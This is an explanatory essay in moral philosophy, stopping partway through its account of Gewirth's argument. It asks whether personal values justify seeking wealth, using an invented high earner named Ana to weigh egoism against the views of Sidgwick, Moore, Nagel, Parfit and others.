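# Personal Values, the Pursuit of Wealth and What People Owe to Others

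## What does it mean to say that someone's values justify seeking wealth?

The ethics of seeking wealth concerns how far people may pursue money that mainly benefits themselves when the same money or hours of work could do more for someone else. It belongs to moral philosophy and overlaps with political philosophy on taxes, wages and limits on fortunes. Ancient philosophers argued about whether a good person must also have a good life. Much of the present debate starts from two articles. J. O. Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" (1958) is about acts that are good but go beyond duty. In a 1972 article, Peter Singer argued that well-off people have a duty to give to famine relief, which most people would call generous rather than required.

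People with high salaries often defend them by pointing to their values. They value security, or their children's education, or not having to answer to a boss, and the money helps them get those things. Whether this is a good defence depends first on what "values" means, because the word has at least three ordinary meanings, which can lead to different conclusions about the same salary.

Ana, an invented example, can work for a trading firm, which would leave her with $180,000 a year after tax, or a public health laboratory, which would leave her with $80,000. She lives well on $80,000. Her choice therefore involves $100,000 a year that she can comfortably do without, plus any difference between a year of trading and a year of laboratory work. Philips (2006), in *The Money Question and the Good Life*, asks how much of their money rich people should devote to fighting poverty, and counts anyone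 with a middle-class income or more as rich. Ana would be rich by that standard in either job.

### Three meanings of "my values"

Ana might mean her own welfare, that is, how well her life goes for her. Philosophers also call this well-being or self-interest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but not good for the painting. Likewise, a gift to charity can be morally good and still leave open whether giving it was good for the giver. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, adds that what is good for a person can differ from what makes the world better. Perhaps some people deserve to do badly, in which case the world improves as their lives get worse. Theories differ on whether welfare consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, but on all of them money matters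 mostly for what it brings.

If Ana means welfare, her values favour the trading firm only if the extra money would make her life go better. It might not, for instance if the firm is many miles from her friends. If it would, she has shown that she would gain from the money, which few people would have doubted. But a stranger would gain from it too, possibly much more. To justify seeking the money, she also needs a premise about how much a person's own gain counts against other people's.

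She might instead mean what she cares about, and people care about many things outside their own lives. In *The Standard of Living*, lectures from the 1980s, the economist Sen (2024) distinguishes what a person achieves as an agent from how well off the person is. Someone who dies winning a fight for a cause has achieved a great deal but is not better off for it. Sen divides helping in the same way. When someone helps out of "sympathy", relieving another person's misery makes the helper better off too. Helping out of "commitment" means helping even though it does not, on balance, benefit the helper. A donation to Oxfam for famine relief, another of Sen's examples, may not benefit the donor at all.

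One familiar reply is that Ana always does what she most wants, so whatever she does is in her own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) counters this with the example of two soldiers, one who throws himself on a grenade to save the others and one who pushes somebody else onto it. Both do what they most want, so if that made an act self-interested, the two would be equally selfish. Heathwood's example is a stranger you will never hear of, who you would presumably prefer did not suffer from migraines. If the stranger is free of them, your preference has come true, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone better.

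The obvious repair is to count only self-regarding desires, those about one's own life, toward one's welfare. Heathwood doubts that this works, because the Red Sox's World Series win was surely good for their fans, even though what the fans wanted was not about themselves. So it is unclear exactly when people benefit from what they care about, but the migraine case still shows that they sometimes do not.

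On this second meaning, whether Ana's values justify seeking wealth depends on what she cares about. If she cares about sailing, her values favour working at the trading firm and buying a boat. If she cares about the clinic where her sister works, they may favour working at the firm and giving the clinic a large gift each year. If she cares about fighting tuberculosis, they may favour working at the laboratory.

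The last meaning is what Ana believes to be good. This can differ from what she cares about, though some philosophers have treated the two as the same. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, starts from Samuel Scheffler's account, on which a person who values opera meets four conditions. She believes that operagoing is good. She is prone to emotions about it, such as ecstasy at a finale or disappointment when bad weather stops a performance. She experiences these emotions as appropriate. She also treats considerations about opera as reasons for doing things. A person can meet the first condition without the other three, for example by judging the Icelandic sagas valuable but having no emotional stake in them. Kubala finds nothing irrational in this, because people can judge any number of things to be good but have limited feeling and time to devote to them.

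Kubala also argues for the converse, that people can value what they do not believe is valuable. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but he becomes a devoted follower of the German team while in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. When the team loses the final, he does not think his disappointment is silly, yet if asked, he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. A defender of Scheffler could answer that Rafael has come to believe it is worthwhile without noticing, or that he values the atmosphere and not the football. Kubala has replies to both objections, though the case remains arguable. Ana's case depends only on the less controversial claim that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it.

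Suppose she sincerely believes that a sick child's recovery matters as much whether the child is a stranger or her niece, but she feels almost nothing about strangers' children and badly wants a house by the sea. Her values support keeping the $100,000 if they are what she cares about, but they seem to count against it if they are what she believes to be good. She need not be a hypocrite for the two to conflict. If she keeps the money, she can truthfully say that she lives by her values in the first sense, even though she is acting against her own view of what matters.

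### What a justification has to show

"Justify" can also mean two things. It can mean showing that Ana ought to keep the money, or only that keeping it is not wrong. The second is easier to show, and it is usually all that a defender of the salary needs.

An obligation is an act that it would be wrong to omit, such as returning a borrowed book by the day one promised. A permission leaves a person free to do something or not, as most people suppose they are free to spend an evening watching television. A supererogatory act is morally good but beyond what morality requires, such as driving a neighbour to the airport at four in the morning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due and first appears in the Latin version of the parable of the Good Samaritan. *Virtue Theory, Ideal Observers, and the Supererogatory* retells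 Urmson's example of a doctor who travels to a plague-ridden city to help, which seems too much to demand of every doctor. Much of the dispute about wealth is over whether a large donation is more like the doctor's supererogatory journey or the obligation to return the book.

A good motive does not make an act right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* points out, someone can act for another person's sake and still do what she ought not to do, for instance because she is wrong about what would help. If motives concerned with the welfare of others do not guarantee that an act is right, there is no reason to think self-regarding ones do. Acting for someone else's sake also need not involve a sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket may ring the box office purely so that someone else can have the seat, and lose nothing by it. Philips similarly argues that showing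 a gift of money would not harm the giver does not show that she must make it. That requires a theory of right action as well as a theory of what is good.

Such theories rest on reasons, and here one distinction matters a great deal. Suppose Ana has a reason to phone a friend. It could take either of two general forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adapts from Thomas Nagel:

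- For any person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The first is an agent-neutral reason. Its "if" clause doesn't refer to the person who has the reason, so calling a stranger who would be just as pleased would do just as well. The second is an agent-relative reason, because its "if" clause does refer to that person, *p*. Suppose Ana says "the money would make my life better". If she means that it would make *someone's* life better, everyone has that reason, and it favours whoever would gain most. She can justify preferring herself to people who would gain more only if the fact that the life is hers matters in itself.

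In the sense that matters for Ana, being impartial means counting equal benefits equally, whoever receives them. A nurse with one dose of painkiller is impartial if she gives it to the patient it would help most rather than to her cousin, who is also waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that impartiality in its broader sense is fundamentally a formal notion that also applies outside morality, and that most people are quite partial towards family and friends.

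Consequentialism is the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, judged impartially. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, spending an evening watching television is wrong if one could do more good at the food bank, and spending it at the food bank is wrong if one could do still more by delivering medical aid in Africa. On this view no act is supererogatory, or beyond what duty requires, because one is always required to do the most good one can.

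Many philosophers object that this asks too much. Many also object that it permits acts that are wrong, because they believe in constraints, which are duties not to do certain things even when doing them would lead to a better outcome. A constraint against lying, for example, rules out lying on an insurance claim to give the payout to a hospital. If the trading firm made its money by deceiving clients, a constraint would count against Ana's working there however much she gave away, so we will assume that the firm does not deceive them.

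### Wanting, earning, keeping and spending

When people ask whether Ana may seek wealth, they tend to judge several things at once: whether she may want it, earn it, keep it and spend it on herself.

Wanting wealth is not an act, so the definition of obligation does not directly apply to it. When people call someone greedy, they are judging that person's character. Ana can long for the trading firm's salary and still take the laboratory job, and someone who hardly thinks about money can end up with a lot of it.

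The question about earning is mostly about work: what the trading does to other people, what the laboratory loses without her, who would fill the post instead. A good answer here may have no bearing on the pay. Some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in the entry on moral demands, think people are free to decide the main course of their own lives, even when another career would benefit others a little more and cost them nothing extra in the ordinary sense. That freedom might let Ana choose the trading floor. It does not obviously let her keep what the trading floor pays, since she could give away $100,000 a year and have exactly the same career. (Giving it away would rule out other plans, such as retiring at forty-five, so perhaps the freedom stretches some way towards the money too. That would need its own argument.)

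People can also keep wealth without having earned it. An heir, for example, has to decide how much of an inheritance to keep.

Keeping money is different from spending it. Ana could invest the money and give it all away at sixty, or use it to pay for her father's care. Even if she is free to keep it, there may be limits on how she spends it. Philips suggests three things that rich people could accept without anything bad happening to them: a tithe, an ecological footprint rule and fair trade. The tithe concerns how much they give away, while the other two concern how they spend.

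Someone who says "I earned it honestly, so what I do with it is my own business" draws a conclusion about spending from a claim about earning, without giving a reason that connects them. Critics of the rich make a similar jump when they go from "it is greedy to want that much" to "it is wrong to take the job".

### Where the main positions put Ana

Consequentialists like Singer hold that she must keep giving as long as each gift helps others more than it hurts her, which would probably take her well below $80,000. Scheffler would allow her a personal prerogative to weigh her own good more heavily than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as heavily. Kant thought that people must make the good of others one of their ends, with some latitude about when and how much they help. Liam Murphy would require her to do only what her share would be if everyone else did theirs. Brad Hooker would have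 her follow the rules that would have the best consequences if a large majority of her society internalized them. Jan Narveson holds that she owes distant strangers no aid, so long as she does not harm or interfere with them.

Other positions focus less on how much Ana gives. Advocates of earning to give think some people in her place should take the trading job to donate much of the pay. Theorists of productive justice ask about her labour before her money, since meeting people's claims takes work that somebody has to do. Limitarians hold that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth, a limit Ana might reach only after years of saving. Egoists hold that she ought to do whatever is best for herself, so she ought to work in the laboratory if that is best for her.

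## Could it be right to care only about one's own good?

If egoists are right, Ana should keep as much of her pay as it benefits her to keep, whichever job she takes. Other people's needs would matter only when meeting them benefited her too. She would be required, not just permitted, to put her own good first, so giving money away would be a mistake if it left her worse off.

### Three kinds of egoism

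Philosophers use the word "egoism" for three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines roughly as follows:

- **Psychological egoism:** each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare.
- **Ethical egoism:** a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it is best for her.
- **Rational egoism:** a person ought to do something if and only if, and because, it is best for her, where "ought" is not specifically moral.

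An egoist thinks that an act is right because it is best for the person who does it. Someone who thinks that God rewards every good deed may agree that doing right is always best for her, but she is not an egoist if she thinks the deeds are right for some other reason.

Psychological egoism is probably false. The psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who felt strong empathy for someone in need. If they helped only to end their own distress, they should have helped less when they had an easier way to end it, but they did not. They also did not help less when they believed that nobody would know, or when they learned that few others had volunteered, which should have made refusing feel less shameful. A weaker claim, which Gregory Kavka called "predominant egoism", is more plausible. On this view, people seldom act unselfishly, and when they do, it is mostly for family, friends and favourite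 causes, or when the sacrifice is small and the gain large. But that does not imply that Ana *cannot* give to strangers.

Even if psychological egoism were true, it would not establish ethical egoism. The usual argument is that morality cannot require what nobody could be motivated to do, so if people can pursue only their own good, they can have no other duty. However, people sometimes misjudge their own good. Suppose working at the laboratory would be best for Ana, but she is convinced it would not. Psychological egoism then implies that she cannot aim to work there, while ethical egoism implies that she ought to, so ethical egoism would also require the impossible.

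### Arguments for ethical egoism

One popular argument for looking after oneself is that everyone does best if each person does so, but this appeals to the good of everyone, not only to one's own. People know their own needs better than strangers do, and charity can be clumsy or humiliating. A related argument is that markets turn self-interest into general benefit. All of this may be true in many cases, but it makes looking after oneself only a means to the general good, with no reason to stick to it where it works badly. If Ana's $100,000 would do more good in a clinic than in her savings account, the argument favours the clinic. A real egoist has no basic interest in whether everyone does best, and might well prefer to live among altruists.

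Ayn Rand, the American novelist who wrote *The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964), argued that only egoists take the value of the individual seriously. Each person has only one life. Altruists, as she described them, treat that life as something to be sacrificed, because they hold that only service to others justifies a person's existence. Egoists let each person treat his or her own life as the highest value.

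Rand's argument leaves out every view between these two extremes. Ana could accept a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond when it would only wet her sleeve, and even a duty to give away a tenth of her income, and otherwise live for her own projects. Even consequentialists, who ask for a great deal, count her welfare as much as anyone else's. Showing that it is wrong to treat people merely as a means to others' good would support egoism only if egoism were the only alternative. Rand's premise that each person has only one life is also awkward for her, because it applies to the child in the pond too.

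Rand did not recommend exploiting people. She thought that nobody should sacrifice others to himself, and that the interests of rational people do not really conflict. The second claim is hard to believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people would each benefit from going to a hockey game, but only one seat is left. Egoists can recommend that both people go without contradicting themselves, although some critics disagree, because egoists do not claim that both people must rank the outcomes the same way. An egoist can think that her rival ought to take the seat and still hope that he doesn't, just as a chess player can see her opponent's best move and hope that he misses it.

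Many egoists would rather show that their view is less shocking than it sounds. People who break promises soon find that nobody trusts them, so egoists have good reason to keep their word and help their neighbours. This argument works reasonably well among people who can reward or punish one another, but very poor strangers can do almost nothing for Ana and cannot retaliate. In the encyclopedia's example, an egoist who would profit more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief must rank the opera hall first. So the argument cannot lead egoists to the ordinary conclusion in the cases that matter most to the ethics of wealth.

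Egoism fits some common judgments. Most people think that Ana may keep a job that somebody else would enjoy slightly more. But the view that people may give their own good some extra weight would explain that judgment equally well, without implying that Ana may ignore the famine.

### The objection that egoism is arbitrary

The American philosopher James Rachels thought that egoism fails for the same reason as racism. According to the lecture notes *Rachels, Ch 6*, he argued that the egoist divides the world into herself and everyone else, and must say what makes her special. Is she more intelligent than other people, does she enjoy her life more, or does she have needs that they lack? If she were starving, she would go to almost any lengths to get food. On his view, there is no relevant difference between her and people who are starving now, so if her needs should be met, theirs should be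 too.

The egoist can answer that she doesn't claim to be special. Her principle is agent-relative, meaning that each person has reason to promote his or her own good, and this applies to the starving stranger as much as to her. A white supremacist, by contrast, thinks that white people simply matter more. This is a fair point, but it does little to defend egoism, because a more careful racist could say that everyone ought to favour their own race, and most people would still find that arbitrary. The egoist has to explain why favouring oneself is any less arbitrary.

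An egoist might say that she simply prefers her own welfare, as someone might prefer anchovies to broccoli. But a preference that can settle what to have for dinner cannot settle whom to help, since "I like blue-eyed people" is no defence of helping only the blue-eyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a better reply, that some reasons need no further support. For example, when Ana says that she took a job because it would make her better off, people do not normally ask why that matters.

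That is true, and it is good evidence that a person's own welfare gives her *a* reason to act, but egoists need it to be her only reason. If Ana jumps into a pond and explains that the child would have drowned, nobody asks why that matters either. A. C. Ewing objected to egoism because an egoist has to deny that a child's drowning is, by itself, any reason to save her. Stuart Rachels (2002) argues in *Nagelian arguments against egoism* that, for an egoist, the fact that you would suffer is not in itself a reason for me not to torture you.

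An egoist can accept these conclusions without contradicting herself. Stuart Rachels calls egoism "wickedly hard to refute", and according to Oxford University Press's summary of James Rachels's argument, he too conceded that it cannot be logically refuted. But people can have good reason to reject a view they cannot refute. Most people are far more confident that they should save the drowning child than they are of any premise an egoist could offer.

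### Sidgwick's dualism

Egoists can also stop making claims about what is moral. They might concede that keeping the money is perhaps wrong, but ask why Ana should do what is right if it is worse for her. This view is called rational egoism, and most ethical egoists probably meant something like it all along.

One rival to rational egoism is the instrumental theory of rationality, which holds that people ought to do whatever best satisfies their preferences. If Ana cares more about ending tuberculosis than about her own comfort, then on this theory it is rational for her to give until she is worse off, while rational egoists must consider that a mistake.

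The most influential discussion is by Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian (a consequentialist who judges outcomes by how much welfare they contain). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), his masterpiece first came out in 1874. He looked for principles that still seem self-evident after careful reflection. Prudence and benevolence passed this test, but "I ought to keep my promises" did not.

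Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, states the principle of prudence as "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". People may prefer a pleasure today to a larger one in ten years because the later one is less certain, but not merely because it is later. The principle of benevolence is that each person ought to give anyone else's good as much regard as his own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know about or bring about. (His argument for it, which compares the parts of one life with the lives that make up the whole, raises problems of its own.)

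Prudence as stated only rules out favouring one part of one's life over another, and a benevolent person can accept that. But Sidgwick also thought that someone who finds benevolence self-evident may still find it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end, and he said he held this view himself. Philosophers call the resulting conflict the "dualism of practical reason". In *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Skorupski asks why this is only a dualism, since Sidgwick had examined a third method of ethics, intuitionism, which holds that certain moral rules are binding in themselves. Sidgwick's answer was that, on reflection, these rules depend on benevolence.

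The conflict would do no harm if prudence and benevolence always required the same acts. Sidgwick looked hard for a guarantee that they do. He thought that selfishness is usually imprudent, because selfish people tire of their pleasures quickly and miss the enjoyment of helping people they love, but he admitted that a few thoroughly selfish people seem happier than most unselfish ones. Sympathy can also lead people to act against the general good, since they feel it mainly for a spouse, a child or a close friend. Relieving severe, lasting misery may be the work for which a person is most needed, but it tends to be less happy work than many other occupations. A God who rewarded benevolence would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick did not find it self-evident that such a God exists.

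He concluded that without a guarantee, practical reason is "divided against itself" wherever duty and self-interest conflict, and people can only follow the stronger of their non-rational impulses. Suppose the extra $100,000 could make Ana's life slightly better or a hundred strangers' lives much better. Even if she reasoned perfectly, she could find no rational way to choose between them.

### Why care about one's own future?

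Sidgwick also saw that egoists need to explain why people should care about their own future. Egoists ask why Ana should give up her own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. One could equally ask why she should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later, or why her own future feelings should concern her any more than other people's do. The question is especially hard for followers of David Hume, who think that a person is only a connected series of experiences with no permanent self behind them, because they must explain why one part of the series should care about another. Sidgwick did not press the point, because common sense does not ask people for reasons to pursue their own interests.

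Derek Parfit did press this objection, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Egoists hold that it matters whose good something is but not when it comes. If Ana has no desire for a pension now but will want one at seventy, and paying into one would make her life as a whole go better, egoists say she ought to pay. On what Parfit called the present-aim theory, she ought to do what best satisfies the desires she has today, so she may have no reason to pay. If the egoist replies that only the amount of good matters, not when it arrives, a benevolent person can add that it doesn't matter who gets it either. The egoist could say instead that reasons depend on the person who has them, but then the present-aim theorist can say that they also depend on the time. The egoist therefore has to explain why reasons depend on the person but not on the time.

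Parfit also imagined a case in which surgeons put half of Ana's brain into one body and half into another, and two people wake up with her memories, character and goals. It seems reasonable for Ana to care about both in the special way that people care about their own futures. But they are two different people, so they cannot both be Ana. Parfit concluded that the basis for special care is psychological connections such as memory, not identity. Those connections weaken over time. At thirty, Ana may have few such connections to herself at eighty-five, in which case she may have no special reason to save for her old age.

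An egoist can answer that a chain of connections is enough, since Ana at eighty-five remembers being sixty, and at sixty she remembered being thirty. Some people naturally care about their distant future selves, while some young people see no reason to make sacrifices for the stranger, possibly an unlikeable one, they will become. Parfit's cases show that egoists have as much to justify as anyone else, because rational egoism is not the minimal view that everyone accepts before adding moral demands. The cases do not, however, refute rational egoism.

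### Can evolution break the tie?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to settle Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and impartial benevolence in favour of benevolence by asking why each principle seems self-evident. Ancestors who looked after themselves tended to leave more descendants, so people would find egoism attractive whether or not it was true. Its appeal is therefore no evidence for it. Helping strangers impartially would rarely have helped anyone reproduce, so the appeal of benevolence needs another explanation, and De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that people grasp it by reasoning.

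One difficulty is that natural selection does not obviously favour egoism. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins, who together would carry as many of his genes as he does. Roger Crisp has long argued that concern for oneself and one's relatives is as far from pure egoism as from pure benevolence. Kahane (2014) adds in *Evolution and Impartiality* that evolution easily explains the belief that one has some reason to look after oneself, but that believers in benevolence share this belief. Egoists differ in thinking that there are no other reasons. In a small community where everyone knew everyone, people who thought this way probably left fewer descendants.

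In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a later reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) grant that evolution would not select for egoism as such. But they argue that furthering one's own interests normally helps one's genes, while impartially helping strangers normally does the opposite. They now describe their argument as "persuasive but not decisive".

Kahane's main objection is more serious, because it applies even if they are right about egoism. If evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few offspring. So if an evolutionary explanation undermines egoism, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. Benevolence would then tell people to give equal weight to everyone's good without any idea of what that good is. But if people may keep trusting their conviction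 that pain is bad despite its evolutionary origin, egoists may do the same with their belief in egoism.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have answered that animals avoid pain without believing that it is bad, so evolution need not have produced that belief in us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same seems true of egoism, since people look after themselves without believing that they ought to. The evolutionary argument therefore does little to decide between the competing views.

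In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with their article, Crisp (2025) still thinks that egoism can survive the evolutionary argument at least as well as benevolence can. But he has come to doubt egoism for a different reason, though he defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in 2006. He imagines rational beings on two distant planets. Those on one are willing to throw away value for no reason, while those on the other are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whether a benefit is their own. The wasteful beings now seem to him more open to the charge of irrationality than the unselfish ones. That seems right, and it counts against the egoist, who has to say that the unselfish beings are making a mistake. But it does not follow that Ana is making a mistake if she gives extra weight to her own life.

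### Is it always irrational to act wrongly?

Suppose, then, that Ana has some reasons that come from her own good and others that come from other people's. Sidgwick thought there were no truths about which are stronger. In *Conflicting Reasons*, Parfit (2016) holds that there are such truths, though they are imprecise. On his view, impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but people sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly.

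Parfit's example is a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Consequentialists think that you ought to save the stranger. Parfit argues that the moral reason against saving yourself is weak, because the outcome would be only slightly worse, while your reason to go on living is very strong. If consequentialists are right about morality, saving yourself would be wrong but not irrational. He thinks that insisting that even the weakest moral reason always outweighs any other reason would be like Cardinal Newman's view that one small sin is worse than the extreme agony of all mankind.

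Singer and de Lazari-Radek disagree. The stranger has more years to lose than you do, so her interest in being saved is stronger when considered impartially. Your reason looks so much stronger only because you see it from your own position. They suspect that people also confuse what would move them in a shipwreck with what they have good reason to do. They reply to Newman that a writer on etiquette could use the same comparison to show that strong reasons of etiquette sometimes outweigh weak moral ones. They also worry that morality loses much of its importance if people can knowingly do wrong without going against any decisive reason. But they accept that an exception would do little damage if it covered only extreme cases, such as when someone would have to make a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to very many people who are already better off.

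Parfit's view seems more persuasive than his critics', because they rely on the evolutionary argument, which is weak, to discredit the intuition that one's own life matters specially. But his view supports Ana less than it may appear to. In the shipwreck, you stand to lose everything and the stranger would gain only slightly more, whereas Ana already lives well on $80,000. Unless the rest of the money would matter nearly as much to her as to the people she could help with it, impartial reasons probably outweigh her self-interested ones, as they do in many other cases.

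## Does valuing one's own good commit one to valuing everyone's?

Weighing Ana's interests against other people's makes sense only if other people's interests give her reasons to act, which an egoist would deny. Several philosophers have therefore argued that a person's concern for her own good, which even egoists accept, commits her to concern for everyone's. If any of them is right, and Ana wants the $100,000 because she values her own life, she is also committed to accepting a reason to spend it on somebody else.

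### Sidgwick: the point of view of the universe

Sidgwick aimed his argument at egoists who make claims about what is good, and not only about what they themselves ought to do. With Ana as the egoist, it goes like this:

1. Ana's happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not only good for her.
2. From that point of view, the equal happiness of any other person is just as good.
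3. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at one part of it.
4. So Ana ought to accept the principle of benevolence, and care about other people's equal happiness as much as her own.

Skelton (2019) explains in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* that Sidgwick thought premises 2 and 3 self-evident. The egoist supplies premise 1, often without noticing. Sidgwick's example is a man who says nature designed him to seek his own happiness. Ana might say it would be good if she never had to worry about money again. She would then be making a claim about how the world should go, and it is hard to explain why it should go well only for her.

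A more careful egoist says only that she ought to seek her own happiness, without claiming that it is good from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, saw no way to argue her out of this. Pointing out that selfishness is often imprudent would only persuade her to promote the general happiness as a means to her own.

Sidgwick also noticed that any proof of this kind is peculiar, because it has to start from the egoist's principle and end by overruling it, whereas a proof normally stays consistent with the premises the listener accepts. He thought the most one could do was show that the egoist's principle is true as far as it goes but needs a more comprehensive principle to complete it. But the careful egoist does not claim enough for anyone to show her that.

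### Moore: is anything good only "for me"?

G. E. Moore, whom Sidgwick had taught at Cambridge, thought that the careful egoist was talking nonsense. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his book *Principia Ethica*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Ana's happiness gives her a reason to pursue it only if her happiness is good.
2. Nothing is good merely "for her". Whatever is good is good absolutely.
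3. Everyone has a reason to promote whatever is good absolutely, as far as they can and as long as it does not get in the way of something better.
4. So if Ana has a reason to pursue her own happiness, everyone else has a reason to promote it too, and she has the same kind of reason to promote theirs.

Moore defended premise 2 by considering what "good for her" could mean. Suppose Ana says that a house by the sea would be good for her. She might mean that the house would belong only to her, but then it must be good absolutely that she alone should have it. She might mean that the house is the only thing she ought to aim at. Moore thought this could be true only if aiming at it were her best way of doing good overall, which would make egoism merely a strategy. She might mean that she wants the house or thinks it good. If she is wrong that it is good, she has no reason to pursue it, and if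 she is right, it is good absolutely. Or she might mean that it is fitting for people to aim at what will be theirs, but then the fittingness is good absolutely. Moore concluded that egoists contradict themselves, because they have to say that each of a huge number of different things is the only good.

Moore's list leaves out the most ordinary meaning, which is that Ana's life would go better for her if she had the house. Skelton adds that an egoist could avoid the word "good". She could say only that if something would make her happy, that gives her a reason to pursue it.

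The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad found a different mistake. In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, Broad (1942) describes an egoist who admits that her happiness is good and that anyone else's equal happiness is equally good. But she denies that she has a duty to produce good regardless of who gets it. She thinks each person's ultimate end is his or her own good, so there is no single state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim. Her view is no more contradictory than advising both hockey fans to take the last seat. Broad also pointed out that an argument like Moore's would refute pure altruism, the view that each person ought to aim only at the good of others. That view may be quixotic, but it is not self-contradictory, even though it also gives people different ends. Ana's end would be the good of everyone except Ana, and her sister's would be the good of everyone except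 her sister.

Broad's reply also damages Sidgwick's argument, more than Sidgwick expected. An egoist can say that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, accept that other people's is equally good, and still deny that she ought to aim at good in general. Sidgwick and Moore both needed the premise that she ought to, which is more or less what egoists reject to begin with.

Moore seems to have accepted something like this. Skelton reports that in a later book, *Ethics*, Moore no longer called egoism contradictory. He admitted that nobody could prove it false, and said only that he found it self-evident that people must do whatever has the best effects on the whole, however much they lose by it. That is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks people have at least some reason not to ruin their own lives.

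Broad thought that common sense rejects egoism "out of hand as grossly immoral". He said most people believe they owe a great deal to parents, children and benefactors, and much less to people who are merely fellow sentient beings. This view, like egoism, gives different people different ends, so someone who rejects Moore's argument need not be selfish.

### Nagel: one person among others

Thomas Nagel tried a different approach in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He did not begin with what is good, but with how people think of themselves. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, gives a short account of his argument, which one can set out like this:

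1. When something hurts Ana, she takes this as a reason to make it stop.
2. She can also think of herself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real, and she still thinks that there is a reason for the pain to stop.
3. Thought of in this way, it is simply somebody's pain. The reason therefore does not depend on its being hers, and anyone who could stop the pain has it.
4. Other people are equally real, so Ana has a reason to stop their pain too.

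Nagel supported this with a question that parents often ask their children: how would you like it if someone did that to you? If a stranger were tormenting Ana, she would resent it as well as dislike it, because she would think that her pain gave the stranger a reason to stop. But to a stranger she is just some person or other. So she must think that a person's pain gives other people reasons simply because it is a person's, including the pain of people she torments.

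An egoist can reject premise 3. She can think about herself as impersonally as Nagel asks and conclude only that Ana has a reason to stop Ana's pain, and that other people have reasons to stop their own. But she then has to give up resentment. She can run away from her tormentor or hit him, but she cannot complain that he is ignoring a reason to stop. Very few people could live like this. The argument is therefore quite strong against actual people who call themselves egoists, but weaker against a perfectly consistent egoist.

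Resentment also covers too few cases to support the conclusion. Ana would resent a stranger who stamped on her foot, and probably one who had spare food and watched her starve, but she would not resent a stranger for failing to buy her a house by the sea. If resentment shows which of her reasons she expects others to share, she expects them to share only some.

Nagel came to a similar view. In the original book he had argued that all acceptable reasons are agent-neutral, or at least derive from agent-neutral ones. In a postscript he claimed only that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral reason, and allowed that the agent-relative reason might keep some force of its own. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he no longer thought that every agent-relative reason has such a counterpart. Someone who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, but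 that does not give other people a reason to help him.

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1980) argues that one person's pain gives everyone a reason to want it relieved. He calls it "crazy" to wonder how the pain of a man groaning in the next bed could give anyone else a reason to want him to have a painkiller, since pain is obviously awful and the other man's is just as awful as one's own. Nagel thought that pleasure, basic needs, freedom, self-respect and access to opportunities and resources also give everyone reasons. He contrasted these with "reasons of autonomy", which lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe as coming from things that people value by choice and that do not determine what their lives are like from the inside.

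Nagel's explanation, as Korsgaard presents it, is that a person has only limited authority to decide what is good for everyone to bring about. Suppose someone wants a statue of herself on a university campus after her death. It would be odd if her wish gave everyone a reason to put one up, since she has no special standing to decide how the campus should look. But she does seem to have the authority to decide whether her own headache is bad, since it is hard to think who else would.

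This should worry Ana more than the original argument did. She keeps her reason to want a house by the sea, and can admit that the house doesn't matter to anyone else. The pleasure it would give her does matter to everyone, but so does everyone else's pleasure. Hungry people's needs, however, give everyone a reason to help, including Ana, while hungry people have hardly any reason to care whether she gets the house.

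### Gewirth: what every agent must claim

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth looked for a starting point that nobody could give up, and chose the fact that people act for purposes. In outline:

1. Whenever Ana acts, she acts for some purpose that she considers worth pursuing.
2. She could not pursue any purpose without freedom and some degree of well-being.
3. So she must claim a right to freedom and well-being, which other people ought to respect.
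4. Her only ground for claiming this right is that she is an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so she must grant the same right to all of them.

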